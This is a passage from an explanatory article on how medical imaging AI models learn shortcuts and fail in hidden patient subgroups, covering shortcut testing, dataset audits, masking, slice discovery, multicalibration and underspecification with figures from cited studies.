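DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance reflected real signs of covid-19. They found that half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals. For the remaining half, they showed that shared incidental cues were available and that some affected the output. Their conclusion is plausible but unproven because they did not show how much of the performance those cues accounted for.

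### Why encoding an attribute does not prove using it

A neural network converts an image into a long list of intermediate numbers, then combines them in a weighted sum to produce its estimate, such as a disease score. To test whether the network encodes an attribute such as age, a tester leaves the network unchanged and fits a new set of weights that predicts age from the same numbers. If this works, the numbers contain information about age, but the network's estimate may not depend on that information. For example, if there were two intermediate numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, the disease score could depend only on $h_1$ while $h_2$ tracks the patient's age. The test for age would then succeed even if age had no effect on the score.

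The same caution applies to the networks that identified hospitals and scanners almost perfectly. Their accuracy proved that the cues were available, but the evidence that the disease models used them came from the five engineered datasets and the matched test sets.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) turned this distinction into a method. The researchers took a model that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays and fitted new weights to predict age from its intermediate values. The average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network built to predict age, so the model encoded age weakly.

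They then retrained the model with a second output that predicted age. A training setting determined whether the network was encouraged to encode age or discouraged from doing so, and how strongly. They trained five networks at each of 25 values of this setting, which gave 125 versions of the model. For each version, they measured how strongly it encoded age, its AUC for effusion, and how much its error rates varied with the patient's age. If the error rates vary more with age in versions that encode age more strongly, the method attributes the variation to a shortcut.

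The researchers checked the method by altering the data. In the original dataset, patients with effusion averaged about three years older than those without, and the rank correlation between age encoding and unequal performance was 0.22. When the researchers selectively dropped patients to widen the gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. The biased data also gave a slightly higher AUC for effusion (0.90 against 0.88), so a developer choosing by AUC would have preferred the model with the stronger shortcut.

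The comparison also showed that how well a model encodes age reveals little by itself about how much its performance varies with age. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

In a model for skin conditions, the method did not find a significant age shortcut, despite several signs of one. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne much more often in older patients. Changing the strength of the encoding did not significantly change this inequality, so Brown and colleagues looked for another cause. The negative result is fragile because the correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07), not far below the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as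 a shortcut for effusion.

The p-value also depends on how many versions of the model the testers train, so training more might have changed the result. The method requires testers to name an attribute, have a record of it for every patient, and be able to retrain the model many times. An outside reviewer who has only the finished model cannot use it.

Newer tools make some of this easier but still need the user to name the attribute to check. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detectors in one program. Three of the 13 detectors benchmarked in the paper raised a false alarm every time on artificial data with no shortcut, so the paper advises users to leave those three out when counting how many detectors agree. Many of the others measure whether a model encodes an attribute, which doesn't show that the model uses it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation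 of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) uses explanation methods to sort images by where a model seems to rely on a known attribute, and finds that one dataset can contain several such patterns with different error rates.

### Auditing the data before training

A developer can also look for potential shortcuts before there is a model to test. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a procedure called G-AUDIT, which gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute $A$ reveals about the outcome $Y$:

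$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the invented two-hospital data, the uncertainty about who is ill is 0.65 bits, and knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.54, so the hospital's utility is 0.11 bits. (G-AUDIT also corrects for chance, so its published scores are on a different scale.)

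Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. If the disease affects the image, the procedure trains separate networks on ill and healthy patients, so they cannot infer the attribute from signs of the disease. An attribute is a potential shortcut if it scores high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to a public collection of 25,331 images of malignant and benign skin lesions.

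| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height and width of the images were detectable even though the researchers had resized them all to the same dimensions. The original height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. A team that checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three most suspicious attributes.

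To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, made it similarly useful for predicting the answer, and trained a model on them. The AUC fell by about 0.2 when they tested the model on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was always detectable and real associations rarely reverse completely.

G-AUDIT needs a record of every attribute it examines and an expert to distinguish artefacts from genuine signs of disease, which would also score high on both measures. It flags possible problems in a dataset but does not show what a particular model will learn. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version, provides some evidence that these flags are sound. It compared the method's results with hundreds of trained models and reports that the method reliably identified nearly imperceptible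 artefacts.

### Tests that do not require a named cue

Masking can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut even when the tester doesn't know what the shortcut is. The tester only needs to know where in the image the disease should be visible, so that they can cover that area and check whether the model still detects the disease. If it does, it must be using something else.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, studied 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. They trained models on full images, on images with the lungs covered, and on images showing only the lungs. With a rectangle covering the lungs, models still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. For pneumonia, a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached an AUC of 0.60. Models trained on full images did better when the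 lungs were covered than when only the lungs were visible.

That last result does not necessarily mean that the models made no use of the lungs. Cutting an image along the outline of the lungs creates edges that were absent from a model's training images, which may cause errors. Some conditions are also visible outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A rectangle removes more of this evidence than a precise outline does, but a tester still has to decide which remaining signs are legitimate.

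The same researchers examined 1,345 photographs of the eye for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc. The AUC was 0.58 or lower with the disc covered and 0.78 with only the disc visible, as one would hope. But when they slightly enlarged the visible area for either the healthy or the ill group alone, the AUC of the disc-only model rose to 1.0. The model was sensitive to the apparent size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma. Masking cannot reveal a shortcut inside the region where the disease appears.

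*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) presents DECAT, a method for testing cancer models that combine two kinds of measurement, such as images of tumour tissue and records of gene activity. DECAT checks whether a predictive pattern appears in both measurements and stays stable when the mix of patients changes. A pattern that predicts well but shifts with the mix of patients is probably due to a confounder, even if nobody can say which one. When the evidence is unclear, DECAT returns "indeterminate".

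Most of the validation used simulated data, where the researchers knew the right answer. When a confounder had at least a moderately strong effect, DECAT identified it in 58–83% of cases for some types of model and in only 23–45% for others. For two types, it misclassified the confounder as biology shared by both measurements in 20–25% of cases. More data did not fix this, and for one of the two, the error rate rose from almost zero with 50 patients to 22% with 1,000.

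The researchers also applied DECAT to data from 8,979 real patients with 32 types of cancer. They report that, without access to anyone's cancer type, it detected confounding by cancer type that the AUC did not reveal. They could confirm the finding because the records included cancer type, so this is a fair test of the method, but only for a confounder that had been recorded. DECAT also relies on the confounder's effect varying between groups of patients. If the effect is the same in every group, as with the portable scanners at the two invented hospitals, the stability check cannot detect the confounder.

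## Failures confined to a subgroup of patients

A model that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs does badly on patients who do not have a tube yet. When such a group is small, the model's failures on it barely change the overall figures.

### Good averages and failing groups

The numbers in this example are invented. A model detects 95% of ill patients, except in one group that makes up 2% of them, where it detects only half. Its overall sensitivity is

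$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.941$$

The failure lowers overall sensitivity by less than one percentage point. A tester who suspects the group and looks at it separately has too few patients, because a test set with 500 ill patients contains only ten members of the group. If the model detects five of them, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 24% to 76%. Something is clearly wrong, since a model with a true sensitivity of 95% would do this badly about once in 16,000 tests. But the tester can't tell whether the model misses a quarter of these patients or three quarters. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of the estimate would take about 96 ill members of the group, which requires 4,800 ill patients in the test set, or 48,000 patients altogether if one in ten is ill.

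A milder failure would probably go unnoticed. If the model's true sensitivity in the group were 80%, it would detect at least eight of the ten patients about two times in three, and few testers would find that result alarming.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, give a formula for the worst case. If the overall sensitivity is $S$ and a group makes up a share $x$ of the ill patients, the group's sensitivity can be as low as

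$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

A model's sensitivity for a group is lowest when every ill patient it misses belongs to that group. The studies reviewed by Walston and colleagues had a median sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women, so sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. For any group smaller than the share of ill patients missed, the lower limit is zero. Black patients typically made up 9.8% of the patients in the datasets, so a model with an overall sensitivity of 90% could miss every ill Black patient. Walston and colleagues use each group's share of all patients, which is correct only if the illness is equally common in every group. These figures are limits, not estimates, but a reader who has only the overall sensitivity cannot rule them out.

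### Recorded groups, intersections and hidden subgroups

The easiest groups to check are those in the records, such as women or patients over 65. But a model can do equally well in every recorded group and still fail where two of them overlap. In the next example, also invented, each cell shows how many of 100 ill patients the model detected.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 98 | 82 |
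| Women | 82 | 98 |

The model detects 90% of cases among men, among women, among younger patients and among older patients, but it misses nearly a fifth of cases among older men and younger women. A tester will find this only by checking the four combinations of sex and age.

A hidden subgroup has no label in the test data, so developers cannot isolate it by sorting the records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a medical imaging paper, points out that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have. In the collapsed lung example, the X-rays came with a diagnosis but no record of whether the patient had a chest tube (chest drain).

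### Hidden stratification in three X-ray collections

When one label covers several kinds of case, a model may perform much better on some than on others. "Lung cancer", for example, includes both solid and partly solid tumours. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They measured it on three collections of X-rays, using finer labels from a radiologist.

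| Task | Measure | Overall | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Subtle fractures 90.0%, cervical fractures 91.1% |
| Abnormal bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware 0.98, degenerative joint disease 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain 0.94, without one 0.77 |

The Adelaide hip model, which kept its AUC of 0.99 on matched test sets, still did worse on some types of fracture. Cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, made up 13% of the 643 fractures but, by these figures, about seven of the twelve that the model missed. The result for subtle fractures is less certain because there were only 38 of them. The model missed about four, which gives a confidence interval for sensitivity of roughly 76% to 96%.

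The labels in the bone and joint collection contributed to the failure, because they marked as abnormal only 60% of the images in which the radiologist saw degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure matters much to patients, since the disease is rarely an urgent or surprising finding.

The collapsed lungs matter much more, because an untreated collapse can kill. In the test set, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. When the model predicted a collapse, it was right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% for those without. So the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly measured performance on patients who had already been diagnosed and no longer needed the model.

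A radiologist found this group by looking through the missed cases and noticing that many had no drain. The researchers then tested whether a simple program could have found it. The program sorted the images of collapsed lungs into clusters using the network's intermediate numbers for each image, then picked out a cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, a difference that a person comparing the images could well spot. The program was of little use on the bone and joint images, where cases of degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

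### Testing many groups or few

A tester who checks only a few groups may leave out the one where the model fails, but checking many groups can produce false alarms. In another invented example, a tester checks 100 groups, each with 40 ill patients. The model detects 95% of ill patients in 99 of the groups and 80% in the other. The tester flags any group in which the model misses five or more ill patients. This rule has a 92% chance of flagging the failing group, but each of the other 99 groups also has about a 5% chance of being flagged, so the tester can expect about five false alarms.

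A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. Here that lowers the rate from 5% to 0.05%, so a group needs nine misses to be flagged. False alarms almost disappear, but the chance of catching the failing group drops to 41%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced the search program Slice Finder, compares this correction with less strict methods, such as limiting the share of flagged groups that are false alarms. It warns that when samples are small, many apparent problems arise by chance.

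The tester can instead use the lenient rule as a first screen, then collect 40 new ill patients from each of the six or so flagged groups and apply the rule again. The failing group is flagged both times in 85% of such audits, and at least one sound group is flagged both times in only about one audit in five. Because the second round covers about six groups instead of a hundred, the tester can also take a larger sample from each.

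The second sample also gives a fairer estimate of how bad the failure is, because groups are flagged partly by chance and so tend to look worse in the first sample than they really are. A subgroup result from a search before release is best treated as a suspicion until it is confirmed on new patients.

*SubROC* (2025) describes a version of this for testers who cannot collect more data. The program splits the dataset in two, searches one part for groups where the model performs unusually, and tests those groups in the other part. For each group, it draws 1,000 random sets of patients of the same size, with the same share of ill people, and checks how often a random set gives a result as extreme. It then corrects for the number of groups tested. Splitting the data makes small groups even smaller. With an even split, the ten patients in the first example would become about five in each half.

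### Clustering a model's errors

Such searches need features that can define a group. Images do not come with a list of these features, so a program must first propose groups of similar images on which the model does badly. Computer scientists call this slice discovery, where a slice is a subgroup of the data. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) noted that these methods were not yet widely used on medical images.

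*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method with three steps. The first converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. Domino does this with a separate network trained on images paired with text, so a picture and a phrase that describes it also get similar lists.

The second step sorts the images into groups. A statistical model assumes that each image belongs to one group $S_j$, and adjusts the groups to make the following sum as large as possible across the images:

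$$\sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z \mid S_j)\, P(y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, $y$ the true label and $\hat{y}$ the prediction of the model under test. Members of a group should therefore look alike and have the same kind of error, such as illness that the model missed. The setting $\gamma$ controls the balance between similar appearance and similar error. If it is too high, the groups may contain many errors but have nothing visible in common, while groups formed with too low a setting may be easy to recognise but contain no errors.

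In the third step, the program describes each group with a phrase. It averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase from a large collection that best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems involving photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each problem, they already knew of a group on which the model failed. Some groups were rare in the training data, some involved a misleading association, and others had many wrong labels. Domino found the group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers warn that tools of this kind could give developers a false sense of security.

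The precision of the groups depends on the embedding. In tests on photographs, the groups were nearly 15 points less precise when the researchers used the tested model's own intermediate numbers, as in the earlier experiment with chest drains, than when they used a separate network. The gap was much smaller for misleading associations, presumably because a model that relies on a cue must keep information about it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task. If differences in how images were taken cause errors, the affected images may therefore not be close together in the embedding.

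The 36% also doesn't measure how many false leads Domino produces, because the researchers scored only the proposed group that best matched the known one. A method could propose any number of meaningless groups without lowering its score. A person who looks at a group can also misjudge what its members have in common, so *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), an evaluation with human participants, treats each person's description of a group as a hypothesis and checks it separately.

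### Searching for patient descriptions

Hospital records contain named features, so a program can describe a failing group in terms that a doctor would use. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), from Johns Hopkins University, the FDA and elsewhere, describe one such program, AFISP, in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. They tried it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They had built this model to imitate one that 19 hospitals had used. Their model had an AUC of 0.986 on the records of 60,998 hospital stays.

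The user first chooses the features that may define a group, in this case 91, most of them illnesses. AFISP then finds which combinations of features go with the largest errors and collects the worst-performing part of the dataset, at a size the user sets. The AUC was 0.919 for the worst 5% of patients. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.944, the AUC of a comparison model, and the AUC for the worst 10% was also below it.

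Next, a rule-learning method looks for combinations of up to three features that distinguish this worst tenth from everyone else. AFISP tests each combination against the minimum, corrects for multiple comparisons and discards those with only a small effect. Thirteen groups remained. The lowest AUC was 0.81, among 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by more than one feature, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them.

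For comparison, the researchers ran Slice Finder on all 34,716 groups that could be defined by one or two features. It flagged 748, including all 13 that AFISP had found, and many of the 748 overlapped heavily. In 50 trials on artificial data with one planted failure, Slice Finder found the failure 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). AFISP was much faster when there were many features.

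An exhaustive search would turn up some groups where even a sound model appears to fail by chance. If each of the 34,716 groups had ten ill patients and the model had a 95% chance of detecting each one, it would still detect five or fewer in about two groups. AFISP's groups are unlikely to be chance findings, because the smallest contained 306 patients and the estimates were fairly precise.

The lower AUCs in these 13 groups may not all reflect a flaw in the model. Across a whole hospital, many of the pairs used to calculate an AUC consist of a very ill patient and a fairly healthy one, and those are easy to rank. In the group with both sepsis and respiratory failure, where the AUC was 0.83, every patient is in danger, so ranking them would be harder for any model. However, the model could be improved for the group with anaemia and lung disease. When the researchers added more of these patients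 to the training data, the AUC rose both within the group and overall.

AFISP can only find groups that are present in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on patients with HIV. If the test set contains few or none of these patients, no search will reveal the failure. All the patients in their study came from one hospital network, so they could not check whether the 13 groups would reappear elsewhere.

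### Discovered groups in real X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They defined 15 groups on one set of images and measured the model's performance on 22,281 others, so chance errors on the test images could not affect how the groups were defined. They compared the results with those for 17 groups based on recorded features such as sex, age, ethnicity and the direction of the X-ray beam. They corrected for multiple comparisons when counting significant differences.

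| | Discovered groups | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Accuracy significantly different from the rest | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |
| Range of sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| Sensitivity significantly different from the rest | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

The discovered groups differ more, but part of the difference comes from the method, which uses the model's own predictions to form the groups. A group made up of every patient the model called ill would have a sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 100%, however good the model was. One of the discovered groups is close to this, with 98% for both, and its members mainly share a high score from the model. It was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from the rest.

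Other groups are harder to dismiss. In one made up largely of heavy men, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. After Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ill patients and its accuracy on healthy ones) on 200 labelled pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, the gain could easily be due to chance.

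Bissoto and colleagues do not report how often such groups are spurious, and a rate would be hard to calculate because nobody has a list of the true groups in real X-rays. Four of their 15 groups did not differ significantly from the rest in accuracy, and eight did not in sensitivity, though some of these may have been too small for a real difference to show. A significant difference also does not prove that a group's members have anything meaningful in common. One group had no strong link to any recorded characteristic. Two others contained many patients with support devices such as tubes, but their sensitivities were 39% and 15%, and nothing in the records explained the gap.

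The researchers also tested the method on images to which they had added two artificial marks. It separated all four combinations of the marks, but the researchers had deliberately made the marks easy to detect and strongly associated with the disease. This shows that the method can find an obvious hidden group, which is much easier than finding a subtle one.

The choice of embedding also affected what the program found. It linked none of the groups to lung disease when it used a network trained on general photographs and captions, but linked four when it used one trained on biomedical images. With the biomedical network, it also found a group of older patients in whom the model detected only 17% of enlarged hearts, but it no longer found a link with body weight. A developer who ran only one version would have missed a group that the other found.

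### Subgroup results for commercial products

Published tests of commercial products rarely include even the simplest of these checks. Walston and colleagues looked for studies that tested radiology products on the market and recorded which studies gave results by sex, age or ethnicity. They found 545 studies of 252 products, according to *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), a summary from their own university, Osaka Metropolitan University. Only 77 of the studies (14%), covering 52 products, gave both the make-up of the patients and the model's performance by group. Such reporting has not become more common over time.

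Missing records do not seem to be the main obstacle. According to the Dutch trade publication ICT&health, 392 of the studies gave the number of patients in at least one group. Of these, 315 published no separate result for any group. Another six gave group results without the number of patients. For 135 of the products, the review found only one study of any kind. The most studied product, a chest X-ray reader called Lunit Insight CXR, had 34 studies, 16 of which included group results.

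When studies do report group results, the groups are often too small. Walston and colleagues calculated that a test of tuberculosis software would need about 140 infected patients of each sex to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 95% in one sex from 85% in the other. If one in ten patients is infected, that means about 1,400 patients of each sex. One published study they examined had 1,232 patients in total, 132 of them infected, which is too few for even one sex. By this standard, 67% of the tuberculosis datasets were at risk of being too small. Sex is the easiest case because it divides patients into two groups of similar size. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, a version of the same formula for unequal groups gives a total about three times as large for infected patients.

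## Why no list of failure modes is complete

With larger test sets, developers could publish reliable results by sex, age and ethnicity for every product, but not for every condition that might make a model fail. This is because conditions multiply when they combine, and records leave some of them out. Models that score equally well on the test data can also behave differently elsewhere, and using a model creates conditions that did not exist during testing. The researchers who developed the pneumonia network withheld it for a similar reason, since they could fix the asthma error but could not list its other errors.

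### Combinations of attributes

Suppose a hospital records 20 yes-or-no attributes for each patient, such as whether they smoke. To define a group by $k$ of these attributes, a tester picks the $k$ attributes and then a yes or no for each, so the number of possible groups is

$$\binom{20}{k} \times 2^k$$

| Attributes combined | Groups |
|---|---|
| One | 40 |
| Two | 760 |
| Three | 9,120 |
| Any number | 3,486,784,400 |

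The last figure is $3^{20} - 1$, because each attribute can be yes, no or ignored, and ignoring all 20 gives the whole population.

A computer can calculate error rates for 9,120 groups in seconds, but many of the groups contain hardly any patients. If three attributes are unrelated and each applies to a tenth of patients, only one patient in 1,000 has all three.

Most combinations are probably harmless. Slice Finder searched 34,716 groups of hospital patients and flagged about 2%, many of which overlapped. The other 98% may include failures in groups too small to test properly, but real failures are evidently much rarer than combinations. The table therefore shows how long a complete search would take but does not estimate how many failures it would find.

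Knowledge of causes can shorten the search. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose it by measuring creatinine in the blood. Most patients have a routine test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may also be tested at other times. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours (2.2% to 2.4%), but among patients with a creatinine sample, the rate was 5% to 6% before noon and about 9% after it. Someone who knew how the wards worked would therefore check whether the model relied on the time of day before trying thousands of less likely combinations.

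A list of failure modes only helps with causes that somebody has thought of. Medical knowledge would not have suggested that the original height of a photograph mattered in the skin lesion data, or that one department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a way to protect a huge number of groups without collecting a separate sample for each. Ordinary calibration requires that about 25% of all patients with an estimated 25% risk of illness turn out to be ill. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a chosen family, such as all groups defined by up to four attributes.

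Let $x_i$ be the model's estimate for patient $i$, and $p_i^*$ the patient's true risk given the recorded features. Let $S$ be a group in the family $\mathcal{C}$, and $S_v$ the members of $S$ whose estimate is $v$. The model is multicalibrated, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S_v}\left[x_i - p_i^*\right]\right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every } v$$

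(The full definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because very few patients may share a particular estimate.)

To build such a model, a program starts with any set of estimates and looks for a group in which they are wrong on average. Suppose the model gives some older smokers an estimate of 25%, but 32% of them are ill. The program raises their estimates to 32% and searches again. Correcting one group can make the estimates wrong for an overlapping group, which the program then corrects too. The process eventually ends because each correction brings the estimates as a whole closer to the true risks.

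The number of patients required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For a fixed tolerance and minimum group size, going from 9,120 groups to 3.5 billion multiplies the researchers' upper limit on the number of patients by about 2.4. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model can also be accurate, predicting nearly as well as the best model in any set the developer chooses.

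This is the best answer to the problem of combinations, but it requires many more patients when groups are small or the tolerance is tight. In the same formula, making the smallest protected group ten times smaller multiplies the number of patients by about 32, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. The general method's computing time also grows in proportion to the number of groups. Faster methods exist for some families of groups, but under standard assumptions in cryptography, no method is fast for all of them.

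A multicalibrated model can also miss every ill patient in a group. If the recorded features cannot distinguish the ill members from the healthy ones, the model may give everyone the group's average risk. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but if the average is below the threshold for a scan, nobody in the group gets one.

The guarantee also applies only to outcomes like those in the records, for patients from the same population. Asthmatics with pneumonia died less often under past treatment, so even a multicalibrated model would have rated them low-risk. If the hospital changed how it treated them, or another hospital with different patients adopted the model, the guarantee would no longer hold.

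### Attributes missing from the records

Multicalibration cannot protect a group that the recorded features do not pick out, such as the patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. An attribute may be missing because nobody thought to record it or because someone removed it. The kidney data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but to protect their privacy, the version that D'Amour and colleagues used had no free-text notes and no rare diagnoses. Nobody could have used that version to check whether the model failed for people with a particular rare disease.

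An unrecorded attribute may leave traces in the recorded ones. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney model without the time of day. They could still predict the time of day from the network's intermediate numbers with 85% accuracy, presumably because other features, such as the pattern of blood tests, vary over the day. A program that clusters errors could in principle use such traces to find a hidden subgroup. But the model could also use them to make its predictions, and some attributes leave no trace. In the invented example where doctors sent the mildest asthmatics home, nothing in the records showed how severe anyone's asthma was.

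### Models that differ only outside the test data

Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value in the training data, which we can call $x$. A model that gives them the weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ then calculates

$$b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 = (b_1 + b_2)\,x$$

If two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always match in the training data, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. One model might rely entirely on $x_1$ and another entirely on $x_2$, and no test on similar data could distinguish the models. At a hospital where the features differ, one model might work and the other fail.

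This is a simple case of underspecification, in which many models score equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. Which one a developer gets may depend on the random numbers that set a network's starting weights. In the asthma problem, by contrast, the misleading pattern was a real feature of the data, so any accurate model would tend to learn it.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same model several times. For a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, they trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting weights for the final stage of training. They tested each version on 3,712 images from familiar types of camera and 287 from a type that was not in the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera type, and the difference was larger than the smaller sample would explain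 (p = 0.007). Two versions had almost identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. This is good evidence that the versions had learned different things, though the p-value does not show that the differences were large enough to matter to patients.

The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For three of the four skin types the researchers tested, chance could easily explain the variation. For the other, type IV on a standard scale of skin colour, the p-value was 0.03, based on 798 images. Four independent tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance about one time in nine. The researchers call these results exploratory.

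They trained 15 versions of the kidney model, using three kinds of network and five random starts for each. They then shifted the time of day in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Before these changes, the gap between the best and worst versions within each six-hour period was about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. Afterwards it was between 1.6 and 2.0 points.

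That is a modest increase, but two versions with similar scores can make their mistakes on different patients. The researchers compared two versions that differed only in their random start. When they moved early-morning measurements to the evening and removed the extra tests, 1,700 of one version's kidney injury warnings disappeared, as did 1,663 of the other's. Only 646 of these warnings were common to both versions.

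Even simple models can be underspecified. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues predicted the pressure inside the eye from a person's age, sex, body mass index and genes. They sorted the relevant genetic variants into 129 clusters of variants that tend to occur together, then fitted 1,000 linear models, each using one variant from every cluster. They trained the models on 82,309 British people and tested them on another 9,662. Performance varied much more between models when they were tested on 14,898 people of other ancestry, and it was only weakly correlated with performance on the British test group (0.13). British test scores would therefore have been little help to a developer choosing a model for people of other ancestry.

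Later work on medical images has mostly measured this variation on familiar data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) compiles results from studies that trained the same model repeatedly. Scores typically varied by 0.002 to 0.024 between versions, but none of the test sets had more than 188 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports results for three versions of each of several retinal models. The standard deviation of each model's accuracy on 656 familiar images was below 0.01. The study used only one of the three versions for external validation, so its results cannot show whether the versions would have differed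 on unfamiliar images, where D'Amour and colleagues found the larger differences.

Outside medicine, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports a wider split among networks that learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. The five versions of each network began with identical weights and differed only in the order of the training examples. Even in the two set-ups that handled unfamiliar images best, one or two of the five versions did much worse than the rest on all three kinds of unfamiliar image.

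Underspecification means that retraining a model, even on the same data, can change its faults, so a list of failures for one version may not fit the next. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a version will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model and gave them a series of difficult tests. A version's results on one test were mostly weakly related to its results on the others.

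### Conditions created by use

A test on past records leaves out the people who will use the model. Liu and colleagues list several ways users can cause failures, including misuse, ordinary human error and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it.

Suppose a model and a radiologist each miss 10% of fractures, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both examine every X-ray carefully, together they miss 1%. But if the radiologist comes to trust the model and stops looking closely at X-rays it calls normal, together they could miss up to 10%. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so no test of the model alone would reveal the difference. The two would plausibly make different mistakes at first. Liu and colleagues point out that most radiologists' errors are failures to notice something, often because the radiologist did not search the whole image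 or stopped after finding one abnormality. Models do not have those particular weaknesses.

A model may also be used at a different stage of a process from the one its training data came from. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks are missing when a doctor consults the model before judging the lesion.

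Developers can foresee some of these problems, and a trial with real users can measure their effect. But doctors' habits may keep changing after the trial, partly because of the model. A test cannot include habits that nobody has formed yet, though there are few figures on how often such changes cause failures.

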